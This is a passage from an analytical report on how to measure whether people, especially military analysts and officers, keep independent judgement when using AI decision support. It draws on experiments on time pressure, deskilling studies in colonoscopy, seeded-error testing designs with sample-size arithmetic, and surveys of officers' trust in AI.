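The effect of time pressure on reliance seems to depend on when it occurs. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Cao and others that separately varied how long people had to study a case before their first answer and how long they had to reconsider after seeing the advice. Shortening the first period had no consistent effect on reliance, while shortening the second usually reduced it. People with no time to reconsider presumably keep the answer they have. An officer who has already formed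 a view might therefore ignore a recommendation that arrives just before the deadline, even though she would have accepted it if she had seen it first.

The studies also differed in how much time it took to get the advice. In the pathology study, the AI's number was already on the screen. In the Wharton experiments, people had to ask the chatbot a question and read its reply, which used up part of their 30 seconds.

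Relying more on a machine under pressure may also be sensible. Swaroop and colleagues had 316 people use a set of rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Some participants saw timers with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per patient. The accuracy score gives half a point for an inferior medicine, and over-reliance is how often people gave the AI's answer when it wasn't the best one.

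| | Accuracy, unhurried | Accuracy, hurried | Over-reliance, unhurried | Over-reliance, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Own answer first, then advice | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

When the advice came with the puzzle, time pressure raised over-reliance from 41 to 59 percent but hardly affected accuracy. People without the AI did much worse under time pressure, while the AI still scored 0.70 on its own, so it made sense for people to rely on it more when hurried. That would be dangerous if the AI also got worse, for example because the enemy had started using a new kind of decoy. If reliance rises under pressure, an examiner therefore needs to know how well people do alone under the same pressure before she calls the rise automation bias.

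Over-reliance as defined here has the same flaw as the agreement rate, because it counts people who reached the AI's inferior answer on their own.

The design of an experiment can also hide the effect of time pressure. In an earlier test, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. They found no clear rise in over-reliance under time pressure when the advice came with the puzzle. People who had worked with timers kept up much the same pace once the timers were gone. Any study that puts the same people in both conditions could have this problem. The finding also suggests that headquarters staff who are used to deciding in a minute may continue to do so when they have an hour.

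Some researchers nevertheless treat the effect of time pressure as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much programmers rely on AI and tests it by giving them either one hour or four for a coding task. The test assumes that a valid measure should give higher scores to those with less time. If time pressure sometimes reduces reliance, a valid measure could fail this test.

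### What stress and workload measures record

These experiments put people under time pressure, but didn't put them in danger or keep them awake for two nights. Time pressure and fear can occur separately, because an officer can be calm with 30 seconds left or frightened with an hour to decide.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. In response, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran through most of the 1990s.

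TADMUS researchers tested ways of training crews and displaying information. One training method taught officers to build an explanation of what an aircraft was doing, look for evidence that didn't fit it and examine the assumptions they had made to explain that evidence away. A prototype display listed the evidence for and against an assessment and the assumptions behind it. Today's displays could similarly show the analyst which of the truck's features count against "launcher".

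The programme measured team performance, including how teams communicated and whether they assessed contacts correctly. It wasn't designed to measure whether people could resist a machine. On the Vincennes, the machine's altitude data had been right. An examiner who looked only for over-reliance would miss this kind of failure, in which people under stress misread correct information because it doesn't fit what they expect.

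Researchers can now record much more about a person under stress, but each of these measures records something other than independent judgement.

Heart rate rises with fear, effort and movement. Variation in the time between heartbeats often falls when people concentrate or feel stressed. An analyst who is working hard to identify a truck may have the same readings as one who is approving every label the system suggests while worrying about her promotion.

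*Eye tracking* records where people look, for how long and in what order. It is probably the most useful of the physical measures because it can rule some things out. If an analyst's eyes never reached the part of the video showing irrigation pipes, she can't have used the pipes in her decision. Even if she did look at them, she may have seen what the label led her to expect. Pupils also widen with mental effort, but changes in light affect them more.

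*Brain measures* include electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through the scalp, and near-infrared sensors, which detect changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. Both can help distinguish a demanding task from an easy one, but they can't show whether the effort went into checking the recommendation or finding reasons to accept it. Movement also disturbs the signals, which is a problem in a vehicle or a busy command post.

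The *NASA Task Load Index* is a questionnaire. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare the six items in pairs and choose which contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and an item's weight is the number of times they choose it:

workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

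Suppose an analyst rates time pressure 90 with a weight of 4, mental demand 80 with a weight of 5, effort 70 with a weight of 3, frustration 40 with a weight of 2 and performance 30 with a weight of 1, while physical demand has a weight of 0. Her weighted ratings add up to 1,080, which divided by the total weight of 15 gives a workload score of 72. A colleague who approved the same targets without looking at them could also score 72 if a superior had been shouting at him to hurry.

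*Situation-awareness probes* test what people know about events around them. In a method developed by Mica Endsley, the experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks participants what is where, what it means and what will happen next. An officer can answer all of this correctly by remembering the system's output. The probes would reveal more about independence if some questions concerned things the system had missed or got wrong, such as the position of a truck it had not marked. A correct answer would then have to come from the officer's own observation or from a guess. But officers who expect such questions may search for unmarked trucks more carefully than they would in a real operation.

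Experimenters can still use these measures in studies of reliance to check whether a condition meant to be stressful did stress participants, and whether an analyst's errors began when her workload rose. But to show that her judgement was independent, they have to change the evidence or the advice and see what she does.

### Judging before seeing the advice

An interface can require people to give their own answer before they see the machine's. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared three such designs with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. One required a first answer, another made people wait for the advice, and the third showed it only when people requested it. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced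 it most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

Swaroop and colleagues, including Buçinca, repeated the comparison for first answers in the alien task. Without timers, answering first made no clear difference to over-reliance. With timers, it reduced over-reliance from 59 to 44 percent, but accuracy was about the same and people took an average of 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41.

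The delay could slow targeting considerably. At the pace that US army leaders want, 20 people would have 72 seconds for each decision. If answering first added 14 seconds, they would make about 840 decisions an hour instead of 1,000, and the unit would need four more people to keep up the pace. This is only an illustration, since identifying a vehicle and solving a logic puzzle take different amounts of time. But if a headquarters required people to answer first without lowering its quota or adding staff, they would probably rush those answers.

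The delay might help some people more than others. People who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis, the half of participants who relied most on the AI scored 70 percent on hard puzzles under time pressure when they answered first, compared with 55 percent when they saw the advice straight away. The other participants gained almost nothing from answering first. A command could in principle ask for first answers only from officers who need them, or only on hard cases. That would require enough seeded errors to identify these officers reliably, and a way to recognise hard cases in advance.

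Swaroop and colleagues note that experts who answer first may also pay less attention to the advice, even when it's right, because they have put effort into their own answer. An analyst who has already entered "lorry" may feel that changing to "launcher" would make her look careless, especially if her superior can see both answers.

Without timers, people who received advice on only some puzzles relied on it more when it appeared than people who always had it. An examiner who occasionally switches off the system to measure unaided judgement as a baseline might therefore increase analysts' reliance on it in the remaining cases and misjudge how they normally use it.

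For longer tasks such as planning, whether it is better to use a language model early or late depends on the time available. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors. In the scenario, a company had polluted the local water and offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness and wrote an essay defending their decision. They could use a language model for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time or not at all.

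When people had 10 minutes to write an essay, those who had the model from the start wrote better ones. Average scores were 3.80 for those who had it only at the beginning, 3.49 for those who had it throughout, and 2.75 for those without it. With 30 minutes, people who started alone tended to do better. Those who had the model from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Starting alone and getting the model late made the essays less one-sided than having no model, without reducing the number of arguments. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups.

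The essay score awards a point for each valid argument from the documents, each reference to a source and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and deducts points for errors. A language model given all seven documents can list valid arguments, so a hurried participant might improve her score by copying them. The experiment also contained no planted errors, so it can't show who would have noticed a false claim by the model. The memory results may be more relevant to command, because an officer who doesn't remember the underlying reports will find it hard to notice when a later recommendation contradicts them.

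Planners could apply this by drafting alone when they have half an hour and using the model from the start when they have ten minutes. Nobody has shown that these times suit a military staff, which divides the documents among several people who know the subject. The experiment still suggests that using one rule for every situation would be a mistake.

### Explanations, confidence scores and the option to wait

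Designers often add explanations to help people check a recommendation, but an explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a bare prediction with three kinds of explanation written by a language model. Overall, people relied more on correct predictions than on incorrect ones, but they told the two apart best when they saw the prediction alone. The explanations changed how much people relied on the AI but did not improve their overall accuracy. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower, even though timing started only after the full text had appeared. The comparison of correct and incorrect predictions was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

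An explanation is more useful when a person can check it. In the alien task, the AI gave the symptom behind its recommendation, and participants could look up the rule for that symptom. If targeting software classified a truck as a launcher and gave rails under the tarpaulin as the reason, an analyst could look for the rails. If the only reason it gave was that the truck moved like known launchers, she would have little to check in the time available.

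Training seems to help people resist wrong suggestions only partly. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online judged questions about tutoring. When a wrong AI label appeared without an explanation, the tutors gave the wrong answer 66 percent of the time and the online participants 76 percent. These percentages include mistakes that people would have made without the AI. Still, they suggest that studies of online participants may overstate how often trained staff would follow wrong suggestions, but not by enough for an army to ignore the results.

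*Confidence displays* show the machine's estimate of how likely it is to be right. In a 2020 experiment, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that these scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case but didn't make the combined decisions more accurate. To do better when the machine's confidence is low, people need knowledge it lacks. Shaw and Nave recommend confidence scores as a possible remedy for cognitive surrender, but didn't test them.

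A confidence score is only useful if it remains accurate in the field. If the system assigns 95 percent confidence to each of 200 labels, about 190 should be right. A model trained on one country's vehicles may assign the same confidence to unfamiliar vehicles and be right far less often. Analysts who had learned to trust the score during their own training would then have good reason to stop checking the labels, and no sign that the score had become unreliable.

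The choices offered on the screen also affect what an experiment can measure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. In targeting, "I don't know" would mean sending the request back or asking for another drone pass. An experiment that allows only "launcher" or "lorry" can't detect whether the system's advice has discouraged officers from taking either step. At a minimum, a military test should include a button for requesting more information and record how often people press it with and without the advice.

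### Influence from what the system never showed

Asking an officer for a first answer doesn't isolate her independent judgement if the system has already chosen the options she sees. Suppose she picks the smallest of three bombs from a list that leaves out waiting for the workers to go home. If she then learns that the system recommends the largest bomb and keeps her choice, her switch fraction is zero, and by the usual measures she has resisted the system. But if she would have waited had she thought of it, the list affected her choice more than the recommendation did.

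In a 1997 study of airline flight planning, Philip Smith, Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton tested three versions of a planning tool on 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots. Early route suggestions from the computer influenced how participants assessed the situation, how they evaluated the alternatives and which route they chose.

To measure the effect of a missing option, an examiner could randomly assign comparable officers to three groups. All of them get the same scenario, and all can open a file stating that the workers leave at six. One group gets no list and writes its own options. Another gets a short list of three bombs, and the third gets a full list that also includes waiting. Officers in every group can add an option of their own. The numbers here are invented:

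| Group | Officers out of 100 who choose to wait |
|---|---|
| No list | 40 |
| Short list, without waiting | 15 |
| Full list, with waiting | 60 |

Without the software, 40 officers would have chosen to wait. The short list reduced that number by 25, or about 63 percent. The full list increased it by 20, perhaps because it reminded officers of an option they had overlooked, or because they took the option's inclusion as an endorsement.

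The group without a list is therefore essential. An examiner who compared only the two lists would find a difference of 45 and might attribute all of it to the omission. A designer could learn from that comparison what adding the option would do, but a commander would need the group without a list to learn whether the short list had left her officers worse off than they would have been with no software.

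The examiner should also run a second version of the scenario in which the file lists the workers as living in the warehouse, so waiting until six would not help. Officers who proposed waiting because of the file should now propose something else. If 15 out of 100 officers with the short list still want to wait until six, their answer probably reflects a general reluctance to strike rather than anything they read. Records of who opened the file would help explain the result, although opening it doesn't prove that an officer took it into account.

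The same design works for missing information. Half of the officers see an image of children at the warehouse gate among the first twelve images. For the other half, it is the thirteenth, behind a button marked "more images". Both groups can find the image, so if far more officers in the first group refuse the strike, the difference reflects how much officers depend on the system's ranking.

The test measures the effect on a group, but it can't identify which of the 85 officers who didn't choose to wait would have chosen it without the list. To learn about an individual, the examiner would need many scenarios, some with complete lists and some without, and officers would soon learn to look for missing options. That might be good training, but the test would no longer show how they normally behave.

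The experiment also needs many participants. With 100 officers in each group, the reduction of 25 percentage points would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. With 30 in each group and the same percentages, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 3 to 47 points. Fewer officers would be needed if each took part several times, with a different scenario and kind of list each time. Civilians could help find faults in the design, but they would be a poor substitute for officers in the real test because doctrine and experience determine which options come to mind. An artillery officer might immediately think of waiting, while a student might not know that it was allowed.

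In a command post, staff officers may leave out an option before it reaches the commander. If they all use the same short list from the software, asking her to list options from scratch won't restore the ones they left out. To measure this effect, researchers would have to assign whole staffs to different versions of the software, and each staff would count as a single case. Few armies could spare enough staffs for a precise result.

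An examiner can withhold only options she has thought of. To find others, she could collect plans that officers write without the software and compare them with the system's lists across many scenarios. If officers often propose an option the system never lists, she should test that option next.

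## Tracking judgement over months and years

An analyst who catches a wrong label in her first week with a system may miss the same kind of error after a year in which almost every label was right. Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, so they couldn't detect such a change. Testing the same people repeatedly can detect it, and can help show whether the analyst has become worse at recognising launchers or recognises them as well as ever but has stopped looking closely.

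*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 article on medicine, borrows three terms from Berzin and Topol for ways AI can weaken independent ability. *Deskilling* is losing an ability one already had. *Never-skilling* is failing to develop it because the AI did the work from the start. *Mis-skilling* is learning the AI's mistakes, as an analyst might if the software kept labelling irrigation trucks as launchers. Comparing people's scores with their own earlier scores can reveal deskilling, but it can miss never-skilling, because the scores of an analyst who never learned to identify launchers alone would look steady.

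### Measures of dependence and drift

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes four measures for tracking people who work with AI. The measures are meant to distinguish *cognitive amplification*, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone and the person keeps their skill, from *cognitive delegation*, in which the person hands over more and more of the reasoning. Q is performance on a task, such as the share of correct answers. Q_H is the person's performance alone, Q_A the AI's alone, and Q_HA their performance together.

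amplification index = [Q_HA − max(Q_H, Q_A)] ÷ max(Q_H, Q_A)

dependency ratio = Q_A ÷ Q_HA

human reliance index = 1 − dependency ratio

human cognitive drift rate = [Q_H(later) − Q_H(earlier)] ÷ time between the tests

In Di Santi and Florida's example, an operator looking for the cause of a fault is right 70 percent of the time alone, the AI 80 percent, and the two together 92 percent. The amplification index is 0.12 ÷ 0.80 = 0.15, the dependency ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.87 and the human reliance index is 0.13. If the operator's unaided accuracy falls from 70 percent in January to 64 percent in July, the drift rate is −0.06 ÷ 6 = −0.01, a loss of one percentage point a month. They argue that an organisation should improve joint performance only as long as the drift rate doesn't fall below zero.

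The switch fraction is a better measure of reliance on the AI than the dependency ratio, which divides the AI's accuracy by the joint accuracy and doesn't account for whether the person used the AI's advice. If an officer who is right 92 percent of the time alone ignores an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the ratio is still 0.87. Di Santi and Florida label ratios from 0.8 to 1 "AI-dominated", though they call their ranges heuristic. Any AI that is at least 80 percent accurate produces a ratio of 0.8 or more, whatever the person does, because joint accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

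The drift rate is more useful, but the framework has not yet been validated. Di Santi and Florida tested it only on simulated agents and say that studies of people are still necessary. They programmed the agents to learn almost 50 times faster when working alone than when using AI, and to lose skill through repeated AI use. The simulation can therefore test whether the measures would detect a loss of skill, but not whether AI causes one in people.

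The drift rate was a poor indicator of lost skill. Agents that always used the AI ended up with minimal skill, yet their average drift rate was −0.0004, compared with +0.0001 for agents that worked without it. Both figures are tiny next to the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.004. The drift rate was measured at the end of each run, when the dependent agents probably had little skill left to lose. A drift rate near zero can therefore mean that people have kept their skill or that they have already lost it. A headquarters that tracks the recent rate should also report the total change since the first test.

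### Doctors before and after routine AI use

Some of the best long-term evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called polyps on live video of the bowel. Detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen, much as the yellow box marks a truck. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study.

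*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI detection software in late 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the AI-free days of the following three months. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was nearly 28 years.

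Before the AI software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Rogelberg (2025) reported that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected overreliance.

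Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or hurried, not because of the software. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists.

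The results from days with AI somewhat support this explanation. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below the original 28.4 percent. If the software helps doctors find adenomas, as randomised trials suggest, the rate should have risen above the original level unless something else lowered it. The patients or the workload might have changed, or the doctors might have lost more skill than the software could make up for. The difference between the two rates could also be due to chance.

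The fall was also uneven across doctors. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Doctors who start with an unusually high rate often score lower the next time even if nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres that started highest.

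Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. In a letter published under the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor might watch less closely for polyps and take more care to bring every part of the bowel into view. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and others, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, fits this account, since doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori called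 their own study "hypothesis-generating".

A later trial found no clear loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

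| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but some doctors may still have lost skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. For the others, the last phase came on average about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

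The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear some time after the AI is removed, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But an enemy can cut off a headquarters' software without warning, and its analysts may not have time to recover. The headquarters therefore needs to know how well they perform in their first hours without the system.

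Another study, by Taishi Okumura and others, followed 53 doctors at one centre for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had previously found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, while the rest showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, considers this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the software. Doctors may improve over three years whether or not they use AI, so the software could have slowed their learning without causing a decline. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with similar doctors who never used it.

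### Parallels in aviation and the armed forces

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Flying by hand depends on physical coordination as well as judgement, so it is only partly comparable to identifying a truck.

Military writers with similar concerns have proposed safeguards. Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, notes that armed forces kept teaching map and compass after adopting GPS, and recommends that they train both with and without AI. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop intuition by repeatedly exercising their own judgement, and may fail to develop it if AI replaces that practice. They recommend exercises in challenging the system's output, a non-digital fallback, and command records that log bias.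 Defense Opinion's *Human Judgment is the Artificial Intelligence Edge* criticises discussion of AI in the Pentagon for centring on how many tools it has deployed, and recommends that the Pentagon also measure people's cognitive capability. Neither Delaporte nor the Defense Opinion article provides data on whether soldiers' skills have declined.

### A programme for a headquarters

A headquarters that wanted to track its analysts' judgement over time could start testing them before the decision-support software arrives. The analysts would identify vehicles in archived clips whose contents investigators have since confirmed, and their scores would be the unaided baseline. Each later test would draw new clips at random from the same collection, so that the tests stay about equally hard and analysts can't rely on remembering earlier clips.

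If possible, some units, chosen at random, should receive the software six months later than others. If unaided accuracy falls equally in both groups during those months, the software is probably not the cause. In Poland, a comparison like this would have helped separate the effect of AI from the effect of workload.

Analysts who already use the software can still take a first test, but it won't show what they could do before they started using it. Those who have never worked without the software need an outside standard for comparison, such as earlier recruits' scores after training without it.

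Every three months, the analysts would complete one session without the system and one with it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. The session without AI should follow ordinary work with the system rather than a refresher course, or it will overestimate how well analysts would cope if the system suddenly failed. The sessions also give analysts practice, which may prevent some of the decline they are meant to measure. That is good for the analysts, but it means units outside the programme could be declining faster.

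The session with the system would contain seeded errors among many correct recommendations. Some would be wrong labels, and others would be launchers with no box around them. The results from the two sessions should be read together:

| Accuracy without the system | Share of seeded errors caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falls | Analysts can still judge, but check less |
| Falls | Falls | Analysts have lost skill, and may also check less |
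| Falls | Steady | The seeded errors are too easy, or analysts recognise them as tests |
| Steady | Steady | Any decline is too small for the tests to detect |

If an analyst's accuracy has not declined but she catches fewer of the software's errors, she may need more time per target or a different screen. Another course in vehicle recognition would probably not help her much. The headquarters should also record each software update, since a new version's mistakes may be harder to catch.

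### How many seeded errors a comparison needs

Suppose a unit misses 10 percent of seeded errors in the first period and 20 percent in the second. The number of seeded errors it needs in each period to detect such a change is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80 percent power, which means that it would detect a real change of this size four times out of five. With miss rates of 0.1 and 0.2,

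n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196

So the unit needs about 200 seeded errors in each period. Larger changes require far fewer, and smaller changes require many more:

| Miss rate rises from 10% to | Seeded errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 20 |
| 30% | about 60 |
| 20% | about 200 |
| 15% | about 680 |

If one recommendation in 20 contains a seeded error, 200 errors require 4,000 recommendations. At the 72 seconds per decision implied by US army leaders' targets, one analyst would need 80 hours in each period. Seeding errors in one recommendation in five would cut this to 20 hours, but the analyst would soon learn to expect mistakes. A unit of 20 analysts could split the 4,000 recommendations and finish in four hours each.

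The formula assumes that the 200 results are independent. If all 20 analysts see the same ten errors and one of those is unusually hard, that error affects 20 of the results. Giving analysts different errors reduces this problem. The unit would still need more than 200 results if some analysts change much more than others.

With only 20 seeded errors in each period, a test of one analyst would detect a rise in the miss rate from 10 to 20 percent less than one time in six, though it could still reveal a collapse. If two analysts out of 20 stop checking while the rest continue to miss 10 percent, the unit's miss rate rises to 19 percent, which could also result from a moderate decline across the unit. Individual results would show the difference. With ten seeded errors each, those two analysts would miss all ten, while their colleagues would miss an average of one.

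The Norwegian trial shows how uncertain individual results can be, even with hundreds of cases. One experienced doctor found polyps in 78 of 216 patients before using AI and in 74 of 260 after it was removed, a fall from 36.1 to 28.5 percent. If the doctor's skill hadn't changed, a difference that large would still occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. Pedersen and colleagues describe three of the six experienced doctors as deskilled and three as upskilled, but chance alone could also produce that split. Similarly, if a headquarters gives 100 officers a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it should expect about five apparent changes in each period even when nobody's judgement has changed.

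A running total can sometimes give an earlier warning than a comparison of two periods. Okumura's team used a running total method called *cumulative summation*. To watch for a rise in an analyst's miss rate from 10 to 20 percent, an examiner could add 0.69 to the total for every miss and subtract 0.12 for every catch, never letting it fall below zero. About six catches cancel one miss, and the examiner investigates if the total passes a limit set in advance. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* misleadingly describes the method as independent of sample size. The examiner doesn't have to fix the number of trials beforehand, but a few trials still contain little information about a gradual decline.

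### Objections to seeded errors

Analysts may learn to recognise the tests. A planted label might show a vehicle that the enemy doesn't have in that region, or colleagues might describe the clips to one another. The catch rate would then measure how well people spot tests. Examiners can make the tests harder to recognise by using the model's own mistakes on archived footage and showing each clip only once. After a session, examiners can ask analysts which wrong recommendations seemed planted. If analysts can tell planted errors from the model's ordinary ones, their catch rate is weak evidence of how they work on an ordinary day.

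People know when they are in an exercise, even if the errors are well disguised, and they may check more carefully than usual. Their results are therefore probably close to the best they can do. A fall in those results over time would still be worth investigating, because it would suggest that their best has got worse.

Seeded errors belong in a closed copy of the system with no connection to live maps or weapons. A false launcher on a live map could lead to a strike on a civilian truck. An examiner might plan to remove it before anyone approves an attack, but by then another officer might have copied it into a report or a second database. Testing in a closed copy is less realistic, and it gives up a possible benefit of planting errors in live work, where analysts who know that any label could be a test may check all of them.

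During sessions without the system, analysts working on live feeds may miss a threat that the software would have found. To avoid this, one analyst could work unaided on a copy of the feed while a colleague uses the software to monitor the live one.

Seeded errors may also lead people to distrust a good system. Suppose the software is wrong in 2 percent of cases and examiners seed errors in another 5 percent. An analyst who can't tell them apart will conclude that the software is wrong 7 percent of the time, and may start rejecting good advice. Examiners can correct this impression after each session by identifying the seeded errors and reporting the software's real error rate.

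Analysts may resent secret tests, especially if the scores could affect their careers. A commander can reduce the resentment by announcing that tests will take place without saying which recommendations are false. Explaining the errors afterwards also helps analysts learn from them, but it makes those clips useless for later tests. A unit that uses 200 seeded errors every three months would need 800 new ones a year.

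## Surveys of officers and studies of institutional incentives

A headquarters that can't produce 800 seeded errors a year might prefer to ask its officers whether they trust the system, since a questionnaire takes minutes and doesn't require known right answers. Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, has run several such surveys. They show much about what officers want from AI, but they don't record what officers do with its advice.

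### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a *conjoint experiment* from October 2023. In such an experiment, people rate several descriptions of something whose features vary at random, and the researcher works out from the ratings how much each feature matters. This is more informative than asking officers directly whether accuracy matters, because nearly all of them would say yes. The method also gives officers some privacy, since they can give a low rating without saying which feature they disliked.

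The participants were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate officers who may become generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, producing over 800 ratings, according to *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's earlier Modern War Institute article on the same survey. They were a convenience sample and don't represent the American armed forces as a whole.

Each officer imagined a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. The officer then rated nine versions of this technology, which differed in nine attributes:

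- platform (ground, air or space)
- purpose (strikes, or a task such as protection or collecting intelligence)
- precision (moderate, substantial or maximum)
- autonomy (manual, shared with a person, or full)
- number of civilians killed
- number of friendly soldiers saved
- contribution to the mission (low, medium or high)
- regulation (none, American or international)
- another country that uses it, such as China or France

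The ratings ran from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted them to a scale from 0 to 1. Trust averaged 0.70 for systems with maximum precision and 0.59 for those with moderate precision. Because the other eight attributes varied at random, they should be much the same in both groups, so the difference of 0.11 measures the effect of precision, which researchers call the *average marginal component effect*. One step on the original scale equals 0.25 on the new one, so the higher precision raised trust by a little under half a step.

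| Change in the description | Effect (0–1 scale) | Steps on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Precision: moderate to maximum | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Autonomy: shared to full | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Regulation: none to international | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Purpose: strikes to collecting intelligence | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| Contribution to the mission: medium to high | +0.05 | +0.2 |

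The platform and the other country made no clear difference. Lushenko also showed each officer one description twice, before and after the nine tasks, and the two answers matched 87 percent of the time.

He concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI. One of them wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But the average trust rating for fully autonomous systems was 0.59, above the neutral point of 0.5. It fell to 0.47, just below neutral, at the highest level of civilian deaths.

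It is also unclear what officers meant by trust. Lushenko defines it as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. Yet civilian deaths affected officers' ratings almost three times as much as precision did. A bomb can perform as expected and still kill civilians, so an officer who gave it a low rating may have disapproved of it rather than doubted it. The descriptions also told officers how many people a strike would kill and how precise the system would be. On duty, they would have to decide without knowing either. The survey shows which properties would make a system acceptable to officers, but not whether they would notice if a system lacked them.

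The scenario doesn't mention advice to a commander either. The 2024 article presents the ratings as trust in working with machines on the battlefield, while the 2026 paper presents them as trust in AI for strategic decisions. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply the same considerations at every level, and suggests that researchers who disagree write explicitly strategic scenarios. Until somebody does, the ratings are weak evidence about how an officer would treat a recommended plan.

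### Cadets

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American students to become officers. He reported in an article for the Modern War Institute that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The article gives no effect sizes.

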